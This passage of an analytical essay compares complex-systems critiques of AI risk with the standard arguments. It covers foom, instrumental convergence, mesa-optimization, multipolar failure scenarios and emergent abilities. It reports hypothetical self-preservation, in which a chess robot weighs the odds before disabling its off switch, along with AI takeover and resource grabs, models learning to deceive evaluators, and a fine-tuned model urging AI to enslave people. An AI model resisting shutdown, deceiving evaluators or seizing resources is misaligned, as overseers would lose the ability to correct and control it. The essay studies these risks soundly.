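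The critics can reply that weak correction may teach a system to evade correction. A low dose of antibiotic kills the most vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, if developers first train an AI model with evaluators who make many mistakes, the model may learn to fool them. As the evaluators improve, the model can get better at deceiving them in small steps. Developers who began with good evaluators might never reward deception.

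A more basic problem with relying on trial and error is that, in the standard risk argument, AI systems could take control of the future, and people might not be able to correct anything after that. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, part of an AI safety textbook, nevertheless predicts that making AI systems safe will take trial and error. The textbook's *Conclusion* calls AI safety a "wicked problem", which needs continuing effort and flexible plans, unlike a mathematical puzzle that someone could solve once and for all.

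Trial and error can help prevent a catastrophe only if smaller failures come first and resemble it closely enough to learn from. Whether they will may be the most important disagreement between the complex-systems critics and people who expect a single fatal mistake, and complexity theory supports both sides. *Complex Systems for AI Safety* warns that new behaviours can "switch on" as a system grows, so a system that is safe when small may not be safe when large. Pharaoh's ants, for example, form trails in large colonies but not in colonies of 300, so someone who had kept only colonies that small would have had no practice in dealing with trails.

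### Goals that nobody chose

The critics' most distinctive premise is that large systems can develop goals that nobody gave them. An ant colony finds food, builds a nest and defends itself, although each ant follows simple rules. Bureaucracies and companies often try to survive and expand, whatever their founders wanted. The critics infer that AI systems may also develop goals in this way.

One of their examples is more surprising. For parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, society seemed to have the goal of keeping R, the average number of people each case infects, close to 1. When cases fell, people became less careful, and when cases rose, they became more careful. Many policies therefore seemed to achieve little. A simple invented formula shows what may have been happening:

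R = R₀(1 − p) / (1 + C/c)

R₀ is the value of R if nobody takes care, p is the share of infections that a policy prevents, C is the current number of cases, and c sets how readily people respond to cases. The number of cases stops changing when R is 1, which gives C = c[R₀(1 − p) − 1]. If R₀ is 3, C settles at 2c without a policy and at 1.4c with a policy that prevents 20% of infections. That is 30% fewer cases, even though R has returned to 1 as though society had resisted the policy.

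In this example, the "goal" is only the point at which two effects balance, and nobody has to pursue it. The system is also easier to influence than it looks to someone who watches only R. Calling a balance point a goal can help people notice that a system will push back, but it doesn't suggest that the system would plan or look for new ways to reach that point, as the systems in the standard risk argument would.

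Ant colonies behave as if they had aims because selection favoured colonies that survived and reproduced. Something similar may happen to companies, since today's companies are the ones that survived, and their employees usually want to keep their jobs. Training a neural network instead favours whatever scores well, and a network doesn't generally score better by protecting itself. The inference from ants to AI therefore depends on something in the training or sale of AI systems favouring self-preservation. Competition between AI products could do that, since companies will keep running and copying the ones that customers are reluctant to give up.

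The critics acknowledge another gap in the comparison. The animals in a colony and the people in a market adapt to their circumstances, but an artificial neuron isn't an adaptive agent. The critics reply that agents could form at a level between the neuron and the whole network. They compare this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which part of the brain's activity keeps a compulsion going and supplies reasons for obeying it. They also point out that a model in use belongs to a larger system of users, companies and other programs, which certainly contains adaptive agents.

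The point about users is the stronger reply, because it doesn't depend on discovering anything about the inside of a network. People already try new prompts to get round a chatbot's safeguards, and developers respond. But this reply is no longer about the model itself, which may have no aims if they belong to the users or to the larger system. The comparison with compulsions does concern the model, but it shows only that something similar can happen in an evolved brain made of living cells.

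### What regulators and developers would do differently

If the critics are right, developers should give their models good oversight from the start, train them to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, avoid loops in which a model rapidly improves its own abilities, and choose not to build some systems at all. Using many different models could also help, because a fault in one would be less likely to affect the rest. The critics admit that this might backfire, since competition between AI systems with different goals could produce a result worse than any of them is aiming for.

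The critics also want funders to spread their money over more kinds of work, including the safety culture of AI companies, because they think the causes of a good outcome multiply rather than add. Suppose four things must all go right, each with an independent 50% chance. The chance of success is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Raising one of the chances to 100% doubles that to 12.5%. Spreading those 50 percentage points evenly across all four raises each chance to 62.5%, and the overall chance to about 15%. This is slightly better, but the advantage disappears if one of the four is considerably cheaper to improve than the others.

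Kolt and colleagues propose that government regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, should change their rules as evidence comes in, and should sometimes act before the evidence is complete. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard when interim tests find a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results. The reason is that the harm from delay can multiply, while the downsides of acting early usually just add together.

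This can matter a lot. In a hypothetical example, a possible product flaw has reached 10 companies. There is a 20% chance that the flaw is real. If it is, the number of affected companies doubles every week and each loses $1 million. Suspending the product prevents further spread but costs $5 million a week.

| Time until the final test results | Companies affected if the flaw is real | Expected extra loss from waiting | Cost of suspending the product |
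| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 weeks | 160 | $30 million | $20 million |
| 8 weeks | 2,560 | $510 million | $40 million |

If the flaw couldn't spread, waiting would do no extra harm and suspending the product would waste money. The case for early action therefore depends on how a particular failure spreads, which is why Kolt and colleagues tell regulators to look at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems. They leave setting actual thresholds to future work.

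Their premises also raise a problem for their own proposals, because if interventions in complex systems often misfire, early regulation based on incomplete information may misfire too. They would answer that regulators can revise their rules, but revision doesn't always follow the evidence, and making rules easier to revise may also make them easier to abolish. Kolt and colleagues list the president's power to revoke the October 2023 US executive order on AI as one way existing frameworks can adapt, and President Trump used that power in January 2025.

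### The charge that no system can race ahead

The opposite charge is mainly about speed. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated it with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that it goes from below human ability to being able to take over the world, perhaps within days. Hanson thought this unlikely. His argument amounts to this:

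1. Improving something as complicated as a mind takes a very large number of small insights, which build up across a big community of makers and users.
2. A single team or machine working alone can produce only a few of them.
3. Other people can copy or buy much of what the leader achieves.

It follows that AI will probably improve gradually and in many places at once, and that no single system will suddenly overpower the rest.

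Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve one another, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. The team understood the most important new technology of its time better than almost anyone. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made it dramatically better even at making tools. Hanson doubted that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" from the people who build and use them.

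In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Hanson applies the same reasoning to New York. One estimate put the land in the New York area at $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city is organised. Nobody fully understands that organisation, and much of it dates from the time of horses and typewriters. So a genius with a complete theory of cities could in principle design a far better city, attract everybody to it and use the profits to conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, because a city works well when people get a great many details right. Hanson thinks minds are like cities, with parts that depend on one another in so many ways that nobody knows enough to redesign a whole mind at once.

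Hanson noted that the form of life we know seems to have eliminated every rival on Earth, whereas the inventors of farming and industry gained a much smaller lead. He attributed the difference mainly to leaks of information, which competitors can use more easily when they share standards.

### Improving the improver

Yudkowsky replied that farming, industry and Engelbart's tools were the wrong comparisons. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he distinguishes what a process improves from the process itself. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than natural selection, but cats did nothing to make selection work better. Scientists have accumulated enormous knowledge with brains much like those of the first farmers. Inventions such as sex and writing improved the improving process a little, and each began a new era. An AI system that could redesign itself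 completely would leave no part of that process fixed. Yudkowsky concludes that past rates of growth are a poor guide to what would happen next, although he grants that he is also reasoning by analogy and can make only rough predictions.

To explain the difference, Yudkowsky described a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows in a straight line. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. A more general version is

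dx/dt = kxᵖ

where x is the system's ability, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. Each doubling of x then takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before:

| p | Time taken by each doubling |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Twice as long as the last |
| 0.5 | 41% longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter |
| 2 | Half as long |

Much of the debate was in effect about p. Hanson accepted that such a loop could accelerate, but said it would have to be much stronger than opposing effects, such as diminishing returns as the easy improvements run out. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had produced humans from earlier apes under roughly constant pressure, without needing exponentially more time for each step. This is suggestive, but it is a single case, and nobody has a scale for judging whether the steps were equal.

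Yudkowsky also argued that human thinking has so many visible flaws that correcting them would raise a mind well above the human level. He estimated that scientists spend so much time on false leads and silly ideas that the thinking part of their work could be done at least a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't teach anyone how to build a car. He added that a machine able to take over the world would need about ten billion times the productive capacity of one person. A thousandfold gain would fall short of that by a factor of ten million.

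Copying could supply some of this productive capacity. On paper, ten million copies of a machine a thousand times as productive as a person would be enough. This weakens Hanson's premise about working alone, because one owner could run a large community of AI systems that share everything they learn. But the copies would need computers and electricity, which come from the kind of worldwide supplier network Hanson had in mind.

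Yudkowsky's predictions about what would drive AI progress after 2008 look worse than Hanson's. He wrote in the debate that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights. But the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Kolt and colleagues. The language model GPT-3 had much the same architecture as its predecessors, but its larger size let it pick up new tasks from a few examples. This history doesn't fit Hanson's picture of a city very neatly either. Developers greatly scaled up one general method, and the models learned from text written by millions of people, but a single company could own the result.

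AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so part of the loop that Yudkowsky described already exists. How much it speeds things up depends heavily on the steps that remain slow. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If AI does 80% of research work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would go only five times as fast. To go ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up all of the work tenfold. Evidence that AI speeds up most research tasks is therefore weaker evidence for a sudden takeover than it may seem, but automating the last few steps could speed up research a lot. Some of those steps may be experiments that need a fixed amount of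 computer time, no matter how clever the system that designs them is.

Leaks would slow a leading AI project only if rivals had time to use them. Yudkowsky thought that even a two-year "foom" would be fast enough for his argument. Hanson pointed out that if people could see the AI system after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. He also expected AI projects with conflicting values to share less than Engelbart did with fellow scientists.

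Even if Hanson was right about all of this, people might not be safe. He listed farmers displacing hunters among the great transitions of the past, and that happened even though no single farmer raced ahead of the others. His premises do little to rule out the slow route in the standard risk argument, in which AI systems gain influence gradually. His argument is also compatible with the claim that complex systems are hard to steer. Thousands of roughly equal AI systems could prevent any one of them from taking over and still produce a result that nobody wanted.

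### Tools or a vocabulary?

Both charges borrow ideas from the study of complex systems, and some people doubt that the field has much to offer. In *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* (Ammann, 2023), the alignment researcher Nora Ammann discusses this with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka suspected that thinking in terms of complex systems "is usually a trap". He had worked hard several times to understand researchers in the field, including some connected with the Santa Fe Institute, and had come to think that they weren't really saying anything. He argued that fields make progress when their members share a language and a method that can settle questions, as proofs do in mathematics, and he thought that interdisciplinary work often lacks this.

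Ammann agreed that some of the work is hollow, and that one of the papers Habryka mentioned applied a clever method to a fairly arbitrary subject. But she thought the better research shares methods from physics, network science and the mathematics of systems that change over time. Complex-systems research is defined by its methods rather than by what it studies, as biology and economics are, and the bet is that these methods will give insight into very different things. She also thought it better at handling how a system and its environment affect each other. A careless reductionist holds the environment fixed, finds which internal differences matter, and then concludes that everything important is internal.

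*On Complexity Science*, a later essay on LessWrong, describes a similar frustration. The field's main textbook compares its subject to a half-excavated mosaic but, the essay complains, never describes what the mosaic shows. In an imaginary conversation, a spokesperson for the field explains that researchers simulate toy examples and then make sweeping claims, usually that something is hard to predict. The spokesperson also reports one solid success, an index of economic complexity, based on network theory, that has predicted economic growth better than any other measure.

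The essayist found the field easier to understand after hearing a definition from David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute and one of the researchers who proposed the five conditions for emergence. Krakauer asks people to imagine how hard physics would be "if particles could think". On this view, the field studies things that have ideas about their world, including each other. That would explain why it includes economics, evolution and AI but not hurricanes. It would also exclude the Game of Life and Vicsek's particles, although these are standard examples of emergence. A reader of the essay objected that thinking isn't what makes prediction hard, since swirling fluids don't think but are difficult to predict, while almost anyone can predict that an employee will leave if the wages stop.

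The study of ants and flocks has produced tools as well as a vocabulary, because its models make predictions that can turn out to be wrong, such as thresholds for trails and for flocks. The complex-systems arguments about AI have produced little that can be tested this way so far. A regulator can use the terms "feedback loop" and "emergent goal" to decide what to look for, but not to work out how large the loop is or which goal will emerge. Habryka's suspicion is therefore a reasonable description of much of the writing about AI, though it goes too far as a verdict on the field.

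Ammann's point about environments comes closest to a usable tool. Testing the 2010 selling program on a recording of an earlier day's trading would not have revealed the feedback that made the program dangerous, because the recorded volume would not have risen when the program sold. A market of simulated traders reacting to each other might have revealed it. Developers who test an AI agent only on a fixed set of recorded tasks could miss the same kind of problem.

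## How much emergence do those arguments already contain?

The charge that AI risk arguments neglect emergence could refer to two kinds of emergence. In the first, a single system develops a goal or strategy that nobody wrote, and the standard risk argument depends heavily on this possibility. In the second, many systems interact and produce a harmful result, even if each one works as intended. The standard argument makes little use of this second kind, but a separate literature on it goes back more than twenty years.

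### The chess robot's off switch

Suppose someone builds a very capable AI system whose only goal is to win chess games. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, argued that this system would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers were very careful. Nobody would have to program it to protect itself. It would have a reason to stay on because it chooses its actions by how many games they will win, and it can't win any while it is off.

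Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off for good tonight. If it does nothing, it can expect 900 wins. Disabling the switch takes as long as winning five games and leaves it with 995, so it disables the switch. If there is also a 20% chance that the owner will notice and unplug it at once, the expected total falls to 796, and the robot does better to leave the switch alone. The same goal can lead to opposite behaviour in different situations.

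Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same intermediate goals, because those goals are useful for many final goals in many situations. These goals include survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a system that only has to make 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources after it finished, to keep checking that it had really made 32.

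Bostrom described resource acquisition as a "common emergent instrumental goal". The robot's program need not mention switches, so its resistance to being switched off is emergent in the broad sense that nobody encoded the strategy. But the resistance isn't weakly emergent, because people can work it out on paper without running the robot.

The thesis works more like coarse-graining. It replaces the details of a machine's design with a few facts, such as that the machine plans well and that its goal extends into the future. Omohundro said it made no difference whether engineers built the system from neural networks or theorem provers, and Bostrom offered the thesis as a way to predict what a machine will do when its final goal is unknown. Bostrom added that it predicts the machine's intermediate goals but not its specific actions, a limit shared by forecasts about Vicsek's flocks.

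A short description like this is useful only if it fits the system. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of "if X, then Y" responses. It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to do so, so we have no reason to expect it to tamper with its switch. An ant colony similarly brings food home reliably but may ignore a shortcut that any planner would take.

Even for ideal planners, the thesis may be weaker than it sounds. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to study a rational agent with randomly selected desires, and found a bias towards preserving those desires and another towards choices that leave less to chance. These biases are weaker than what Omohundro predicted, which is that almost every sufficiently powerful system will converge on one architecture. Omohundro (2007) had put it more carefully in *The Basic AI Drives*,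 describing the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

### A goal that nobody chose

The chess robot's designers chose its final goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examined how training could instead produce one that nobody chose.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training a neural network is a kind of optimization, since the training program searches for weights that score well. The network it finds may sometimes be an optimizer too. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". Programmers specify the objective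 used in training, but not the network's own objective, which is one that happened to produce good results in training.

Their example is a system that learns to find doors in mazes. All the doors in the training mazes are red, so two different objectives earn exactly the same score:

| What the system reaches | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A red door, as in every training maze | 1 | 1 |
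| A blue door | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that isn't a door | 0 | 1 |

A million more mazes with red doors would not show which objective the system has learned. In a building with blue doors and red fire extinguishers, it might navigate skilfully to a fire extinguisher. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. They offer the comparison as an illustration and say it would not stand up to intense scrutiny.

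A learned goal like this fits the definition of weak emergence better than the chess robot's resistance does. It follows from the starting weights, the training data and the rule for adjusting the weights, but in practice people may learn what it is only by watching the system in new situations. It is also more than a surprise, because the explanation includes a mechanism. Several goals earn the same score in training. Testers can act on that, for example by painting some of the doors blue.

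Krakauer and colleagues might object that the preference for red was already in the training data, so calling it emergent adds nothing. That seems right, but the argument doesn't depend on calling it emergent. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a network that itself runs a certain kind of algorithm, and they warn readers not to picture "some emergent subagent" inside it. Their claim is narrower than the complex-systems critics' suggestion that agents could form inside a network. They also admit that the conditions under which training produces optimizers are very poorly understood.

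In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the related argument that people grow AI systems rather than build them, because engineers understand the training process but not the numbers it produces. This is close to the complex-systems critics' view, although Yudkowsky objects to "emergence" as an explanation. "Grown" doesn't explain much by itself either, since farmers could predict what their wheat would grow into for thousands of years without understanding its genes. But they had seen earlier crops, and nobody has seen what a superhuman AI system does once it no longer needs people's approval.

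These ideas combine emergence and prediction. Training may produce a final goal that nobody foresaw, but a wide range of final goals would give a capable planner the same reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. So it is hard to claim that the standard argument neglects emergence inside a single system. A better criticism is that its proponents are too confident that a planner will emerge, rather than something more like Grace's household robot.

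### Copies, collectives and services

Bostrom's paper covers systems that have rivals in much less detail. Others may already have taken the resources that a late arrival could use. Bostrom also conceded that the strategic complications among several superintelligent agents were not fully understood.

Carl Shulman already addressed part of this problem in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which considers emulations, software copies of human brains detailed enough to do people's jobs. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, make a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Most people would object to being deleted, but some groups of related emulations might accept it for a shared aim. Shulman calls such groups superorganisms, a term biologists use for colonies of social insects. In an unregulated market with fierce competition,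 even a modest advantage in productivity could let these groups outbid everyone else for computers, even if no single owner or emulation intended that result.

The effects could extend to war. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its enemy by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population in retaliation. Ordinary citizens would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat the loss like the deletions it makes every day, and make new copies once it had new hardware. If the copies doubled every two weeks, it would be back to full strength in less than seven weeks.

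Shulman sees both risks and benefits in superorganisms. They could make it easier for one group with bad values to take over the world. They could also help rivals enforce a treaty and avoid destructive competition, because the rivals could staff joint inspection teams with copies whose loyalties each side had tested. The evolutionary argument doesn't automatically apply to current AI systems, because they are not emulations of particular people, although their owners can also copy and delete them freely.

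Bostrom returned to groups in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, he distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One is collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects and which people can improve by adding members or organising them better. It is best at jobs that divide into parts. In the guide's example, someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one.

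The book also discusses multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent takes over the world. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's view that predicting these scenarios also requires analysing how the agents interact. For example, if cheap machines can replace workers, wages could fall below what a person needs to live. If each new digital mind also received a share of a common pool of resources, their numbers would probably grow until resources ran short. The guide notes that the book gives little space to such outcomes, and says this probably doesn't reflect a general view that they are less likely or less important.

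K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) moves further from the idea of a single agent, proposing that very advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a limited task, including the work of developing new services. AI could then improve rapidly without a single system rewriting itself and pursuing goals across the whole world. Drexler saw this as a reason to question the usual picture of a superintelligent agent. So among people who study AI risk, too, thinking about many systems can make the danger from a single agent look smaller.

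### The production web, step by step

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gives one of the most detailed accounts of how many AI systems could cause a catastrophe that none of them planned. In its first version, the story goes like this:

1. Technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do most of their jobs.
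2. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so the rest feel pressure to follow.
3. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with each other. Eventually they can supply everything they need, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who receive generous payments.
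5. Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they would need to see what is going on.
6. Consumers get plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to convince a court that the companies are doing harm.
7. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, everyone depends on them and their facilities are well defended. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

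Critch then changes who does what. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules loosen them after seeing their neighbours' economies boom. The ending is the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that keeps going if someone disturbs it and doesn't depend on which agent carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since the person in front may change and someone who wanders off will probably catch up.

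Shutting down one company might not help. Suppose automated companies produce 1% of an economy's output and grow by 10% a year, while the others grow by 2%. The automated share reaches about 31% after 50 years and 95% after 100. If a regulator closes one automated company, the remaining automated companies can take over its customers, and the trend continues. A tax that slowed all the automated companies to 2% growth would hold their share steady. Critch recommends both giving individual systems better goals and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them.

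This is emergence among many systems, with a mechanism that people can examine, though the story doesn't show how likely the ending is. The story also isn't purely about interaction, because the real objectives of Critch's companies are large, opaque sets of numbers that training tuned for productive business practices. A fully automated company that really served its shareholders could trade in the same web as efficiently as the others, and its shareholders would presumably not want it to use up their oxygen. Companies can still harm everybody through pollution even if each serves its owners well, but the production web also includes much the same flaw as the door-finding system, repeated across an economy.

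Critch's "flash war" scenario doesn't require either system to have bad goals. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks, and each threatens to answer any attack with total annihilation. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the final step doesn't help if they are instructed to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. If each system had a 1% chance of a serious false alarm every year, the chance of at least one such alarm within 35 years would be about 50%. More reliable detectors would lower that figure, but a false alarm leads to catastrophe only because the two countries have threatened each other.

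### Losing control without a takeover

*Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a hypothetical economy in which algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that sell only to one another. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this idea to governments and culture. They trace it to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom described a slow catastrophe that erodes humanity's potential or its core values.

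Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. By their figures, workers receive around 60% of US output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Companies therefore have to pay people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does most of this work, this dependence weakens even if no rights are repealed.

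Suppose workers' taxes provide 80% of a government's revenue. If a tenth of the workers emigrate or go on strike, the government loses 8% of its revenue. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and workers provide only 10%, the government loses 1% when the same share of workers leave or strike. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

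Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI companies and share out the money would move the problem elsewhere, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would help them grow further. This is positive feedback between systems that people usually expect to restrain each other.

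Kulveit and colleagues raise the critics' concern most clearly. They say that society could drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its own instructions, so making every system obedient would not be enough. Unlike the production web scenario, their argument doesn't depend on companies acquiring the wrong objectives in training.

This argument depends on people failing to coordinate for a long time. Employees, voters and company owners would have reasons to resist, and obedient AI advisers could warn them about what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who gives up the benefits of AI may lose out to those who don't, and that this applies to countries as well as companies. They suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?*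 (2026) points to another assumption in such scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A recession, a war or a shortage of computer chips could give people time to respond.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of output that AI produces, the complexity of laws, and the number of major company decisions made mainly by AI. These could serve as summary variables, but their argument has no equation linking them. One of their open research questions concerns the tipping points beyond which people could no longer regain influence. Nobody yet has a threshold for human influence like the one biologists have for the trails of Pharaoh's ants.

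### Where the attention goes

Critics have a stronger case when they complain about how researchers divide their attention. Critch worried in 2021 that almost no researchers thought in technical terms about both existential risk from AI and processes that no single agent controls. A large and growing group did technical work on such processes. Many of them trained groups of AI agents and studied how alliances, shared languages and the overuse of common resources arose among the agents. Critch thought that among people concerned with existential risk, most of the attention to such processes came from the humanities and social sciences.

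Four years later, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that deliberate misuse and sudden takeover by misaligned systems had motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI, including technical methods for keeping AI systems honest and governance frameworks for testing models for autonomy, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho similarly complained in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots had overshadowed political and economic risks. In December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge still described a single self-improving AI as the standard story on the forum LessWrong. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* calls this "AI monotheism" and contrasts it with "AI polytheism", in which many systems compete.

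These are the impressions of people who work on the neglected side, and Critch and Kulveit and colleagues were asking for more work on it. They didn't count papers, researchers or money. But they know the field from the inside, and their accounts agree with each other and with the small space Bostrom's book gives to multipolar outcomes.

Recent papers may be giving gradual scenarios more attention. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes them as a new class and cites four accounts of them from 2025. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control as a separate type of catastrophic risk and classifies it as non-linear and involving many agents. It concludes that much of the response to this risk would have to happen after AI systems are in use, by managing how they become part of society and making sure that people's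 basic needs are met.

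## Do abilities and goals emerge inside a single AI model?

According to the standard risk argument, training will produce abilities and goals that nobody deliberately put into an AI system. Since 2022, researchers have looked for both in language models. They soon found abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, but debated for years whether the suddenness was real. Evidence about goals came later, including an experiment in which a model trained to write unsafe computer code began to recommend violence and say that AI should enslave people.

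### A jump in addition

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its average performance at this improves so regularly with size, data and computing power that they can forecast it with formulas called scaling laws. Particular skills are harder to forecast. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare the difference to that between predicting the weather on a given day and predicting the average for a season. One of their examples is three-digit addition. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the model with 175 billion got 80%.

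Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. One was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected the design or the training method was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing. A model's failure at one size is therefore weak evidence that larger models of the same kind will fail too. Wei and colleagues suggested that tasks models still couldn't do were the best candidates for future emergence.

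### The scoring rule

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer earns credit only if every token is right. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

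| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

When a model's per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, it makes 60% fewer mistakes, yet it still gets almost nine in ten answers wrong. Removing nearly all the remaining mistakes raises the share of correct answers to 90%. Someone who looked only at that share would see a long period of failure followed by sudden success.

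Schaeffer and colleagues wrote the general version as

accuracy ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

where N is the number of parameters, L is the number of tokens in the answer, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The part in square brackets is the accuracy per token, which rises smoothly with N. The exponent L makes the rise look sharper, especially for long answers.

Small tests make the effect worse. A model that gets one answer in 1,000 right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. Large gaps between model sizes also make improvement look more sudden. In the addition example, if each answer has three digits and mistakes are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. The step from 6 to 13 billion parameters is roughly one doubling, and the step from 13 to 175 billion is nearly four. Accuracy per digit therefore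 rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling before the supposed jump and by about 13 points per doubling during it.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved more steadily, without the sharp jumps. They also looked at the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by deliberately choosing a harsh scoring rule. They concluded that some of the reported emergent abilities were mirages, but did not claim that language models can't have any.

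The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, by Leonardo Berti and colleagues, disputes some of this. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong, but its answer is 7,000 too small. Counting wrong digits may therefore be a poor measure of whether a model can add. The survey also objects that one of the graphs uses a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest. A few tasks, including French-to-English translation, showed jumps even with partial credit.

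Both sides have a point about addition. Counting the wrong digits is a better way to track how fast the model is improving, but how often it gets the whole answer right is more useful for deciding whether to use it for accounts.

### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps in performance remain under a smooth measure, so scoring doesn't explain all of them. They compared models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For one token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%.

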